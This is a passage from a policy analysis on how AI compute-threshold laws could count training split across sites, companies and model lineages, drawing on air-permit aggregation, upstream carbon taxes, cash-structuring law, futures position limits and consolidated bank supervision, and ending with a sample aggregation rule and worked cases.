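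On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case, in part because the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and this part of the ruling did not address how to combine the turbines' emissions. But it shows another way a company might try to avoid a rule about fixed sites, by arguing that its equipment isn't fixed. A datacenter law could face the same argument about chips in movable containers unless it specified how long they had to stay in place before counting as part of a site.

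### Charging the fuel supplier

Regulators can avoid many disputes about sites by placing the duty upstream, on the companies that produce or import fuel. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculated that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points could cover 80% of US greenhouse gas emissions. Including some other sources would raise coverage to almost 90% at modest extra cost.

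The advantage is clearest for oil. The country had about 146 refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles, so collecting the tax at refineries would be far cheaper than measuring each vehicle's exhaust. Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Coal had nearly as many mines (1,438) as coal-fired generating units (1,470), and Metcalf and Weisbach preferred to tax the mines partly because the tax could then also cover the methane the mines released.

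Upstream collection works for two reasons:

1. A given amount of fuel releases almost exactly the same amount of carbon wherever someone burns it. Officials can therefore measure the fuel and calculate the emissions.
2. A tax affects prices in much the same way whether the refinery or the driver sends the money to the government. The refinery can pass the cost on, which gives drivers a reason to use less fuel.

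The main exception is fuel that nobody burns, such as oil used in asphalt, for which Metcalf and Weisbach would give a credit. Critics of upstream taxes object that drivers may respond less to a tax they can't see. Metcalf and Weisbach doubted this would matter much, because fuel sellers would probably advertise the tax and large industrial buyers would notice it.

The EU is adding an upstream system for fuel used in buildings, road transport and some smaller industries. It generally regulates the business that already pays excise duty on the fuel, such as the keeper of a tax warehouse, and the directive excludes final consumers. These businesses have had to monitor the emissions from the fuel they supply since 2025 and will later have to buy allowances.

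Running two systems risks charging for the same carbon twice, once when a supplier sells the fuel and again when a factory burns it. The directive requires governments to limit this double counting and provides for compensation where they can't avoid it. An AI law that combined reports from cloud providers and developers would need a similar rule, or officials might add a provider's figure for a rented site to a developer's total that already included it.

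Chip export controls also regulate upstream, but both reasons above are weaker for chips. Fuel burns once and releases a predictable amount of carbon, while the risk from a chip depends on how its owner uses it. A refinery can pass on a tax through its prices, but a chipmaker can't pass on a duty to test a model that doesn't exist yet. Upstream rules can therefore limit or record who gets computing power, but the developer still has to do the safety work.

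### What an AI law can borrow

The functional test that EPA lost in court fits AI training better than the distance test that replaced it. Distance matters for many air pollutants because people near a group of plants breathe the combined emissions. Officials can learn little about a training run from distance, since sites one mile or 9,000 miles apart can produce the same model. EPA ran into difficulty because it tried to base a functional test on a word about location. The phrase "physically co-located" in Executive Order 14110 would have created a similar problem for AI clusters. A better definition would specify the functional link between sites, for example by combining all sites that exchange gradients or parameter updates for the same model.

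In 1980 EPA was wary of functional tests because they could be subjective and require many detailed investigations. That concern is less serious for AI training spread across sites, because an update from one site either goes into the shared model or doesn't, whereas whether a well and a plant are "interrelated" is a matter of degree. The developer's records should show whether the update went in, although an outside inspector might find it hard to tell without them.

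The EU uses capacity to decide which installations are covered and measured emissions to decide how much they pay, an approach that is also worth copying. Officials could use the number of chips a company owns or rents to decide whether it must keep records, then use actual training compute to decide which models need testing. A company that used its many chips only to serve customers would have to keep records but would not have to test a model it never trained.

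European law also provides a fallback when it is unclear who must comply. If nobody can identify an aircraft's operator, its owner becomes responsible. If several people owe the same fuel duty and the ordinary rules don't settle who must comply, the government can designate someone. Legislators could set a similar order of responsibility for decentralised training, with the coordinator responsible first, then whoever publishes the model.

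### Where the comparison fails

Emissions add up regardless of who produces them. Two unrelated plants that release 60 tons each put 120 tons into the air, so a regulator can set an overall limit without showing any connection between them. Training compute adds up to a more capable model only when it goes into the same model. Ten companies that each train a separate model with 10²⁵ FLOP have used 10²⁶ between them, but none has a model with the abilities that 10²⁶ FLOP could produce. An AI regulator therefore has to prove that the compute it counts together went into one model, while a carbon regulator can often ignore whether the sources are connected.

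Emissions are also a much more direct measure of harm than training compute, which only roughly indicates what a model can do. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever chimney it came from. An operator can cover its emissions by surrendering allowances after the year ends, but no later payment makes up for releasing a dangerous model.

The greatest difference is that a model can be copied. Carbon dioxide spreads, but the plant that emits it stays in place, and closing the plant stops further emissions. Someone can copy a finished model to a datacenter that took no part in its training and run it there after every original site has closed. Rules that add sites together can identify a large training run while it is under way, but they don't cover copies of the finished model elsewhere.

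## How does financial regulation stop activity from being split to stay under a threshold?

Money is easy to divide, so financial regulators have long had to decide which separate pieces to count together. US cash-reporting rules count one person's transactions over a day together and make it a crime to split them deliberately to stay under the reporting threshold. Limits on futures trading apply to the combined total of accounts that share an owner, a decision-maker or a plan. Bank supervisors examine international banking groups as a whole. These rules rely on intermediaries that know their customers and keep records, which AI oversight has only in part.

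### Cash reports

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Using several branches doesn't avoid a report, because the regulation in the eCFR's *Aggregation* treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, sets out the rest of the calculation:

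counted amount = all cash in, or all cash out, that the bank knows is by or for one person in one business day

If someone deposits $4,000 at each of three branches of a bank on Monday, the bank must report the $12,000 total. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the threshold on both days. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on Monday also stays below it, because neither bank can see the other's records.

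The Code of Federal Regulations defines the crime of structuring as conducting cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, to evade reporting requirements. A bank therefore only has to add up the transactions in its own records, while the customer is liable for a scheme that no single bank could detect. The maximum sentence under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the offender also breaks another federal law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

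Companies with the same owner are harder to classify. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, considered the case of a man who owned three companies with separate accounts, one of which paid the employees of all three. It decided that common ownership alone doesn't make the companies one customer, and that the bank has to look at all the facts. Paying one company's expenses from another's account is evidence that they don't operate independently, which would be a reason to add their cash transactions together.

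### *Ratzlaf* and the meaning of "willfully"

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino sent an employee with him to local banks, where he bought checks for $9,500 each, and he used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt.

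Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the purchases to avoid the banks' reports, but he argued that he hadn't known this was illegal. The law at the time punished people who "willfully" violated the ban on structuring. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was a crime. The offence already required that the splitting be done to evade the reports, so the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to require something more.

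The majority also thought people might split cash for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. The justices cited an 1873 decision in which the Court approved of paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent stamp duty.

The dissenting justices answered that anyone convicted of structuring has set out to keep information from the government, knowing that it regulates large cash transactions. Most appeals courts had taken the same view.

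The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* reports that prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases because investigators had never collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law, and that people already convicted petitioned the courts in large numbers. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence, effective September 23, 1994, eight months after the decision. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement.

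Congress had already made splitting easier to trace. In November 1988, about three weeks after Ratzlaf's visits to the banks, it required them to verify and record the identity of anyone buying cashier's checks with $3,000 or more in cash. Banks keep these records and give them to the Treasury on request. Under this rule, Ratzlaf's $9,500 checks would still have avoided an automatic report, but the banks would have recorded his name with each purchase. He would have needed 54 checks below $3,000 to cover his debt. An AI law could likewise set two thresholds, a low one for keeping records of computing and a higher one for reporting it.

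### Innocent customers and unread reports

The rules also catch people who earned their money legally. When Congress created the structuring offence, it let the government seize structured money in civil proceedings without proving that the owner had acted willfully. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of the tax authority's structuring investigations and found that about 91% involved legally earned money. Many of the owners ran businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. In 2019, Congress barred the tax authority from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide another crime.

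Reporting also places a heavy burden on banks. Orrick (2026) summarises a letter from two members of Congress, which says that about 21.5 million cash reports were filed in 2025. Banks and other firms also filed 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity. The letter cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of cash reports. At that rate, investigators would leave more than 20 million of the 2025 cash reports unread.

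The unread reports may still be useful, because the prospect of a report may deter some launderers and push others into structuring, which banks can notice. But the figure suggests that the threshold is too low. Regulators have never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation, and $10,000 in 1970 would be worth more than $80,000 today.

ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would also reflect how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A $30,000 threshold would make splitting easier, though, because someone could deposit $100,000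 without a report in four deposits instead of the current ten.

### Adding up traders' positions

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator that brought the *Ooki* case, limits how many contracts a speculator may hold in certain commodities, to stop anyone from building a position large enough to distort the price. Without an aggregation rule, a trader could avoid the limit by spreading contracts across several accounts.

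The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) requires a trader to add together all positions that meet any of these conditions:

- The trader controls the trading decisions, directly or indirectly.
- The trader owns 10% or more of the account or of the company that holds it.
- The holder is acting with the trader under an agreement, which can be implied.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and a fund has the following connections:

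| Who holds the contracts | Contracts | Counted for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| The fund itself | 400 | 400 |
| A company of which it owns 12% | 300 | 300 |
| A company of which it owns 8% | 500 | 0 |
| A client whose trading it directs | 200 | 200 |
| An unrelated firm trading under an agreement with it | 250 | 250 |
| **Total** | **1,650** | **1,150** |

The fund holds only 400 contracts itself, but it is over the limit because its 12% stake makes all 300 of that company's contracts count toward its total, not just 12% of them. The CFTC chose 10% as the threshold because it had generally found that a smaller stake in an account someone else controls doesn't give the owner control over trading.

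A fixed percentage threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A trader could choose a dozen funds that all make the same trades and own 9% of each. The CFTC therefore has a separate rule for accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", which also applies below 10%.

The ownership test can also be too broad, since an investor may own 12% of a grain company without knowing what it trades. The CFTC has added exemptions gradually since the 1980s, including one for accounts run by independent managers. Under the 2016 rule, an owner can also leave out a company's positions by filing a notice that the two trade independently. They must make decisions without knowing each other's trades, use separate trading systems and share no trading staff. If the fund in the table met these conditions for the 12% company, its total would fall to 850.

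Traders found even this version onerous, and the MFA, which represents investment managers, called aggregation across affiliates complex and burdensome. The MFA speaks for the firms that pay the compliance costs, but the CFTC's staff largely accepted the complaint and have waived parts of the rule since 2017. Ropes & Gray (2025) report that the latest waiver lasts until the CFTC writes new rules. Owners now file a notice only if the CFTC or an exchange requests one, and they have five business days to respond. Staff also won't recommend enforcement action over identical trading strategies unless someone willfully circumvents the limits. These changes make the rule much easier to comply with, but officials may not learn that a group is treating its companies as independent until they ask.

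Control and agreement are better tests for AI training than ownership, because an ownership test would miss companies linked only by contracts, such as those behind Composer 2. A test based on agreements could count the computing these companies put into the same model. The independence exemption could also let a group with two laboratories count their training separately if the laboratories shared no parameters, training data or research staff.

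### BCCI and consolidated supervision

A bank can split its operations across countries as well as companies. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banking subsidiaries, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Its managers worked mostly in London, and it operated in about 70 countries.

No supervisor was responsible for the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg's authorities had little power over the holding company because it wasn't legally a bank, and almost all of the group's business took place elsewhere. The Bank of England supervised the British branches but relied on Luxembourg to supervise the rest. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the two main subsidiaries, so neither saw all the transactions between them. BCCI used this structure to hide bad loans and trading losses. Supervisors from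 several countries formed a joint group in the late 1980s, but they didn't close the bank until July 1991, after auditors had reported massive fraud.

Consolidated supervision treats a parent and its subsidiaries as a single bank. Suppose a parent raises $100 million from shareholders and uses $60 million of it to buy shares in its own subsidiary. On separate accounts, the parent has $100 million of capital and the subsidiary has $60 million, but the group has only $100 million to absorb losses because the $60 million is counted twice. Consolidated accounts cancel the internal holding. They also add up loans from several subsidiaries to the same borrower, which may each look small on their own. A regulator of AI lineages would also need to remove double counting and add up activity that is split between entities.

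The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, responded to BCCI with four minimum standards in July 1992:

1. A capable authority in the home country should supervise every international banking group on a consolidated basis.
2. A bank should get consent from both the home and the host supervisor before it opens an establishment abroad.
3. The home supervisor should have the right to gather information from those foreign establishments.
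4. If a host supervisor finds that a bank doesn't meet these standards, it can restrict the bank's operations or refuse to let it open.

The committee can't make law, so the standards depend on national governments. The last standard gives the others much of their force, because banks can lose access to foreign markets if their home country supervises them poorly. The United States had already made home-country consolidated supervision a general condition for new foreign bank branches in 1991. A 1995 European directive required a bank to have its head office in the country where it is registered, a condition BCCI had not met.

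A regulator that supervises a whole corporate group can still misjudge its risks. The American insurer AIG had a consolidated supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, when its derivatives unit brought it close to collapse in 2008. The office later conceded that it should have stopped the unit years earlier from selling the contracts that caused the losses. An AI regulator with a complete list of a developer's sites and subsidiaries would still need staff who understood what the developer was doing with them.

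### Rules for activities and rules for firms

Cash reporting applies to an activity, so Ratzlaf's casino had to report large payments just as the banks did. Exempting casinos would have let him settle his debt in cash without a record. Capital requirements for banks, by contrast, apply to a firm, because they depend on everything the bank owns and owes.

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, a 2022 paper by Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements, sets out a way to choose between the two. It defines activity-based rules as constraints on an activity by itself, and entity-based rules as constraints on a firm's combination of activities. Activity-based rules make an activity safer directly, whereas entity-based rules do so indirectly, by making the firms that perform it less likely to fail.

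Separate rules for bank deposits and loans could miss the danger of combining them. A lender that uses only its shareholders' money can make 20-year loans without fearing a rush of withdrawals. A fund that takes money repayable on demand can keep it in short-term government debt and repay everyone quickly. But a bank takes money repayable on demand and lends it for 20 years, so a rush of withdrawals can ruin it even if most of its loans are good.

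The slogan "same activity, same regulation" is a good guide when the harm comes from the activity itself, wherever it takes place. Borio and colleagues warn against relying on it when the risk depends on what else a firm does, as with large technology companies that offer payments and loans. A payment service run by one of these companies may look like any other, but it shares data, customers and computer systems with the rest of the business. Borio and colleagues argue for more entity-based regulation of such companies.

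The framework is about financial stability, where a firm's failure is a large part of the danger. AI regulators worry less about a developer going bankrupt than about what its models can do, but the distinction between regulating activities and regulating entities still helps. Publishing a model's parameters has much the same consequences whoever does it, which favours applying the same safety test to every publisher of a comparable model. A company that uses one unreleased model to design the next creates a risk through its combination of activities, which supports the proposals for entity-based AI laws.

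The framework handles spread-out training less well when the stages of training involve more than one firm, as they did for Composer 2. Supervising each company separately would not bring those stages together. The CFTC's agreement test comes closer to doing so, since it can connect traders who have no common owner.

### What AI oversight has and lacks

The financial rules work because someone can identify the parties, keep records and report to an authority, and because avoiding the rules carries its own penalty. AI oversight has made uneven progress in meeting these conditions.

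| | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Banks record customers' tax and identity-document numbers | Chips have serial numbers, but no public authority keeps a full register, and training runs have no common identifier |
| Records | Banks keep transaction records in prescribed forms | Cloud providers have billing records, and developers estimate their own training compute |
| Intermediaries with duties | Banks, casinos, brokers and exchanges | American rules make some datacenters check who owns their large customers, but there is no general duty |
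| Central office | FinCEN receives cash reports, and the CFTC receives reports of large positions | No office collects each customer's computing from all providers |
| Penalties for avoidance | Structuring is a crime even if the money is clean | Export rules prohibit evasion, but SB 53 has no offence of splitting a training run |

Even in finance, the rules for identifying a company's owners are weaker than they look. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announces that American companies no longer have to tell the government who ultimately owns them, and that FinCEN will delete what they have already reported. So officials can't use FinCEN's ownership register to connect American shell companies that rent chips for the same developer.

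CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same test of control or 10% ownership to traders on its markets, and CME takes their requests for exemptions. CME can do this as an intermediary because every trade in its contracts goes through it. Cloud providers are in a similar position for rented chips, but developers that own their chips have no such intermediary.

An offence of structuring would be harder to prove for AI than for cash. People rarely have a good reason to buy eight checks for $9,500 each, whereas a developer may need four sites to get enough electricity. Under the purpose test that Congress adopted after *Ratzlaf*, dividing the work would be illegal only if the developer did it to avoid the threshold. Prosecutors would therefore need internal messages or other evidence of motive, and a well-advised company could document a technical reason for every site.

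A compute law can avoid much of the difficulty of proving motive because the developer usually makes the report itself, whereas in Ratzlaf's case the banks had to file the reports. A developer that spreads its training over many sites and suppliers can still report the total, so the law could punish it for leaving part out, whatever its reason for the split. Officials would then need to prove motive mainly when the pieces belonged to separate companies, none of which had a duty to report the whole.

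## Which unit catches which case, and how can units be combined?

No single unit catches every way of splitting up AI training. A rule on training runs misses a very capable model that needed little compute, and a rule on large companies misses a chain of small firms that build on one another's work. Combining units closes many of these gaps, but the law must also specify which pieces officials should add together.

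Six cases show where each unit works:

- (a) A large company trains one model across four sites that it owns, with 8,000 chips at each.
- (b) A large company rents about 10,700 chips from each of three unrelated cloud providers to train one model.
- (c) Three affiliates train one model together. Each owns a site with about 10,700 chips and spends $400 million a year on AI.
- (d) Three unrelated companies modify an open-weight model one after another. The original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each company adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ with 4,600 chips of its own. Each spends $200 million a year on AI.
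- (e) A small non-profit coordinates 1,000 volunteers, who contribute 32 chips each to one model.
- (f) A large company trains an unusually capable model in one building, using 25,000 of its own chips for 70 days, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cases (a), (b), (c) and (e) each involve about 32,000 chips running for 100 days. At the chip speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, that comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Case (e) is hypothetical, since it would take about 230 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

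In the table, "caught" means the rule leads officials to whoever is responsible for the project. Officials may still have to ask what that company or person is training.

| Case | Chip | Cluster | Datacenter | Training run | Company | Model lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rule tested* | *Owners register every advanced AI chip* | *Operators report groups of over 20,000 linked chips* | *Operators of AI sites over 10 megawatts register and name large customers* | *Developers report runs over 10²⁶ FLOP* | *Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI have safety duties* | *Anyone who releases a model has duties if it and its ancestors took over 10²⁶ FLOP* |
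| (a) Four owned sites | Caught: the developer owns the chips | Depends on whether links between sites count | Caught: each site draws about 11 megawatts | Caught: the sites' compute adds up | Caught: it spends enough | Caught: same total as the run |
| (b) Three clouds | Missed: the register names the cloud providers | Depends on whether links between providers count | Caught: all three operators name the developer | Caught: renting doesn't change the total | Caught: rent counts as spending | Caught: same total as the run |
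| (c) Three affiliates | Depends on whether the register shows parent companies | Depends on whether links between sites count | Depends on whether operators name their parent | Depends on whether affiliates' compute adds up | Depends on whether affiliates' spending adds up | Caught: it counts compute by model, whoever supplied it |
| (d) Chain of modifiers | Missed: nothing connects the owners | Missed: each group is too small | Missed: each site draws about 6 megawatts | Depends on whether inherited compute counts | Missed: each company is too small | Caught: the third company brings the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ |
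| (e) Volunteer network | Missed: the register lists 1,000 separate owners | Depends on whether internet links count | Missed: each volunteer's chips draw about 45 kilowatts | Depends on who counts as the developer | Missed: the coordinator spends too little | Depends on whether officials can identify who released it |
| (f) Capable model, less compute | Caught: the developer owns the chips | Caught: all the chips are in one building | Caught: the site draws about 35 megawatts | Missed: 6 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold | Caught: it spends enough | Depends on whether a larger "teacher" model counts |

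### Unexpected results

The rule on training runs misses case (f), which may involve the most dangerous model of the six. The rules on hardware and companies all catch it because they don't depend on how much compute the model took to train. For the same reason, they give officials no information about what the model can do.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover this model but not every model like it. *Beyond Training* describes four techniques that can produce frontier capabilities below a compute threshold, including letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are any less dangerous than one large model.

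In case (b), the chip register could be complete and accurate and still identify the wrong companies. The datacenter rule does better only because it requires operators to name their customers, and shell companies could still defeat it.

Under most of these rules, catching case (c) depends almost entirely on a clause about affiliates. Without one, officials would find three medium-sized businesses. The lineage rule avoids this problem by counting everything that went into the model.

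The lineage rule has the best results in the table, but it relies most on records that developers keep themselves. Tests can often show that two models share an origin, but not how much compute each developer added. This version of the rule also applies only at release, so it can't protect a model during training or cover one that a company keeps for internal use.

Officials may also find it easier to trace who owns chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified held only 15% of the total, according to figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government could probably find more. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. The sites in case (a)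 are close to that limit, and those in case (d) are below it.

### Matching duties to units

Regulators have to identify the people behind a project and then assign each duty to someone with enough knowledge and control to carry it out.

| Duty | Attach it to | Who has the knowledge and control |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and export control | Chip | Makers and sellers know their buyers and can refuse a sale. Owners know where the chips are now. |
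| Physical security | Any site that holds a covered model's parameters | The operator controls access to the building. The developer knows which sites hold a copy. |
| Notice before training | Training run | The developer or coordinator knows the planned total and can delay the start. |
| Testing before release | Model, with its lineage | Whoever releases the model can test it and withhold it. The base developer has earlier test results. |
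| Incident reporting | Incident | Whoever discovers the incident can raise the alarm. The developer can investigate the model's part in it. |
| Whistleblower protection | Company, including contractors and suppliers | Workers may know about hidden risks. Their employers control pay and dismissal. |
| Liability | The step that caused the harm | Whoever controlled that step could have prevented the harm. |

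Incident reporting fits none of the six units well because an incident can begin anywhere in a project. In case (b), a cloud provider might notice before the developer that someone is copying the model's parameters. The provider could send a short first alert and leave the full report to the developer. The duty to report needn't depend on training compute, so it could cover the model in case (f).

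Whistleblower protection has a similar problem, because the person who notices that a developer has hidden part of a training run may work for a supplier. SB 1047 would have protected some contractors and subcontractors, according to CSIS. SB 53 protects fewer people than its critics wanted, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Even broad protection would help less at small sites, which employ fewer people who could report a violation.

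Whoever controlled the step that went wrong should be liable for it. If a thief copies the model in case (b) because a cloud provider left a server room unlocked, the provider should be liable for that failure, but not for the developer's failure to test the model. In case (d), the base developer should be liable for changes it could foresee, and each modifier for the new dangers it introduces. A volunteer in case (e) should be liable only for deliberate harm.

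### A sample aggregation rule

Much of the table depends on wording, so a law with a compute threshold needs a clear aggregation rule. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could read:

1. A model's training compute is all the computing that anyone used to develop it, plus all the computing behind any model whose parameters it started from or merged. Count each operation once. Leave out computing used only to reduce the model's risks.
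2. Ignore computing that ended more than 36 months before the latest stage of training began.
3. Companies under common control are one developer. One company controls another if it holds at least 25% of the voting shares, appoints most of the directors, or can decide what the other trains or releases.
4. People who agree to develop a model together are one developer, even if they never put the agreement in writing. Someone who only supplies computing, data or a finished model is not part of the agreement.
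5. Training runs that exchange parameters or updates are one run.
6. Whoever directs the training must report the expected total before it starts if that total exceeds the threshold, and must then carry out the developer's duties. If officials can't identify that person, the duties pass to the first person who releases the model.
7. Anyone who adds more than 10²⁵ FLOP to a model must report that share and name any model they started from. Anyone who rents out more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computing to one customer in a year must report the amount and the customer's name.
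8. Nobody may divide a project, or leave part of it out of a report, to stay below a threshold. Officials may add the parts of such a project together.
9. Developers who work independently keep separate totals, even if they use the same open-weight model, public data, published methods or datacenter. Someone who trains an unconnected developer's released model with 10²⁵ FLOP or less, and doesn't merge it with another, takes on no developer's duties under this rule.

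The first clause determines what to count, and the clauses on control and joint plans determine who is responsible for it. The 25% figure comes from American banking law, and the joint-plan test resembles the one for futures traders.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports several of these choices. It recommends counting all of a project's compute except work done only to reduce societal risks, and requiring itemised reports. It warns that leaving out discarded branches of training would let developers omit large parts of their work, although the European guidelines appear to allow developers to exclude those branches. It also recommends that regulators accept reasonable estimates, which would help when a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took.

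The sample rule departs from *Practical Principles* on open-weight models. The paper would exclude the compute behind open resources that already existed, so if every model in case (d) were open, the third company would count only its own 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sample rule counts the earlier training too, but its last clause gives small modifiers a safe harbour.

### Applying the rule

In case (b), the developer reports 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each cloud provider reports about 3.7 × 10²⁵, though renting out chips doesn't make the providers developers. If the developer reported only 8 × 10²⁵, the regulator would have a reason to ask why that was less than the providers' total. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as using some of the chips to serve customers.

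The affiliates in case (c) count as one developer if the same parent controls all three. An investor with a 10% stake stays outside the group unless it can decide what the companies train or release. The group may be broader under SB 53. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* says a developer's affiliates could include major investors, whose revenue could then help make a small laboratory a "large" developer.

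In case (d), the total rises to 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the first modification, 9.2 × 10²⁵ after the second and 1.08 × 10²⁶ after the third. All three companies report their shares, but only the third takes on a developer's duties, even though it did no more training than the others. If the companies had planned the chain together, they would count as one developer and have to give notice before the first modification began.

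A chain of smaller changes could still avoid the rule. If five unrelated companies each added 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would reach 1.05 × 10²⁶, but the safe harbour would protect all of them. The anti-avoidance clause would apply if they had arranged this deliberately, but not if they didn't know about one another.

In case (e), the non-profit directs the training, so it has to report the total compute. Each volunteer supplies about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the reporting threshold. If the network had no identifiable coordinator, nobody would have a developer's duties until someone released the model.

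The rule should also leave harmless work alone. Suppose 20 universities share a supercomputer that performs 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, divided equally among 50 unrelated models. Each model has its own total of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because sharing a machine doesn't turn separate projects into one. If five of the universities agree to train a model together with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they count as one developer. They have to report their share but have no further duties, since the total is a fifth of the threshold.

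Suppose 500 unrelated companies fine-tune the same open-weight model. The original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and each company adds 10²³, for a combined total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. No company crosses the threshold, because the rule counts the training compute of a model and its ancestors but not its siblings, so the total for each company's model is only 6.01 × 10²⁵. Someone who merged all 500 models would cross the threshold, because all that training would then have gone into a single model.

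If training the original model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all 500 models would be over the threshold, but the safe harbour would still protect the companies. It would also protect someone who used a few examples to remove the model's safeguards, so incident reporting and liability would have to apply regardless of compute.

### Published combinations

The aggregation rule doesn't cover case (f), because that model's training falls below the threshold even when all of it is added up. A law would need a lower threshold or a second trigger to cover it. If a law has two triggers, its coverage depends heavily on whether a developer must meet both or only one.

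Heim and Koessler use compute as a first filter to select models for further testing. They would also let a law require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. They suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used ones. But if the tests apply only to models above the compute threshold, setting it at 10²⁶ FLOP would still exclude case (f).

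Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue tests, which narrows the law further. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility of several thresholds, any one of which would be enough. One could measure general capabilities, and others could cover specific risks, such as biological weapons. A rule triggered by either compute or company spending would catch case (f), but it would also cover companies that spend heavily without building anything dangerous.

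Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes checks at several points in a model's development. They could include risk assessments and pre-approvals, reports on datacenter use, and a "release gate". An international agency would help coordinate the national systems. Datacenter reports could help regulators check what a developer told them before training, much as the cloud providers' figures do in case (b).

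Other proposals pair rules on models with rules on hardware. Rahman recommends combining model rules with the registration of large clusters, supported by chip registries and whistleblower programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of them combine several such measures:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
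| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 |
| Official approval before training | 4 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | 2 |

The proposals concentrate on preventing violations at facilities that officials already monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first at finding hidden facilities, because sites get harder to detect as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if developers learned to train such models across many small clusters. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign detection to intelligence agencies. Monitoring smaller clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive, and skilled developers might disguise their traffic.

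American states have also created a combination, by attaching different requirements to laws with similar scope. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), California's law covers transparency, New York's adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's, signed in July 2026, adds independent audits. The three laws share much of their scope and many definitions, so a developer doesn't have to count its compute in three different ways to comply with them all. They also share California's gaps, because each depends on the same kind of compute threshold.

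### The case against layering

Each additional layer creates paperwork, some of it about the same events. Under the sample rule, both the developer and the cloud providers would report the computing in case (b). Having both reports helps officials check the figures, as long as they don't count the same computing twice. A draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have required large developers to report safety incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A single form sent to both would give them the same information with less work.

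Compute reporting would at least produce far fewer reports than banking does. If all 20.2 million frontier chips ran at the speed and utilisation in these examples, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, enough for at most 25,000 shares of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if a supplier and a user both reported every share, there would be about 50,000 reports worldwide, compared with the 21.5 million cash reports that American firms filed in 2025.

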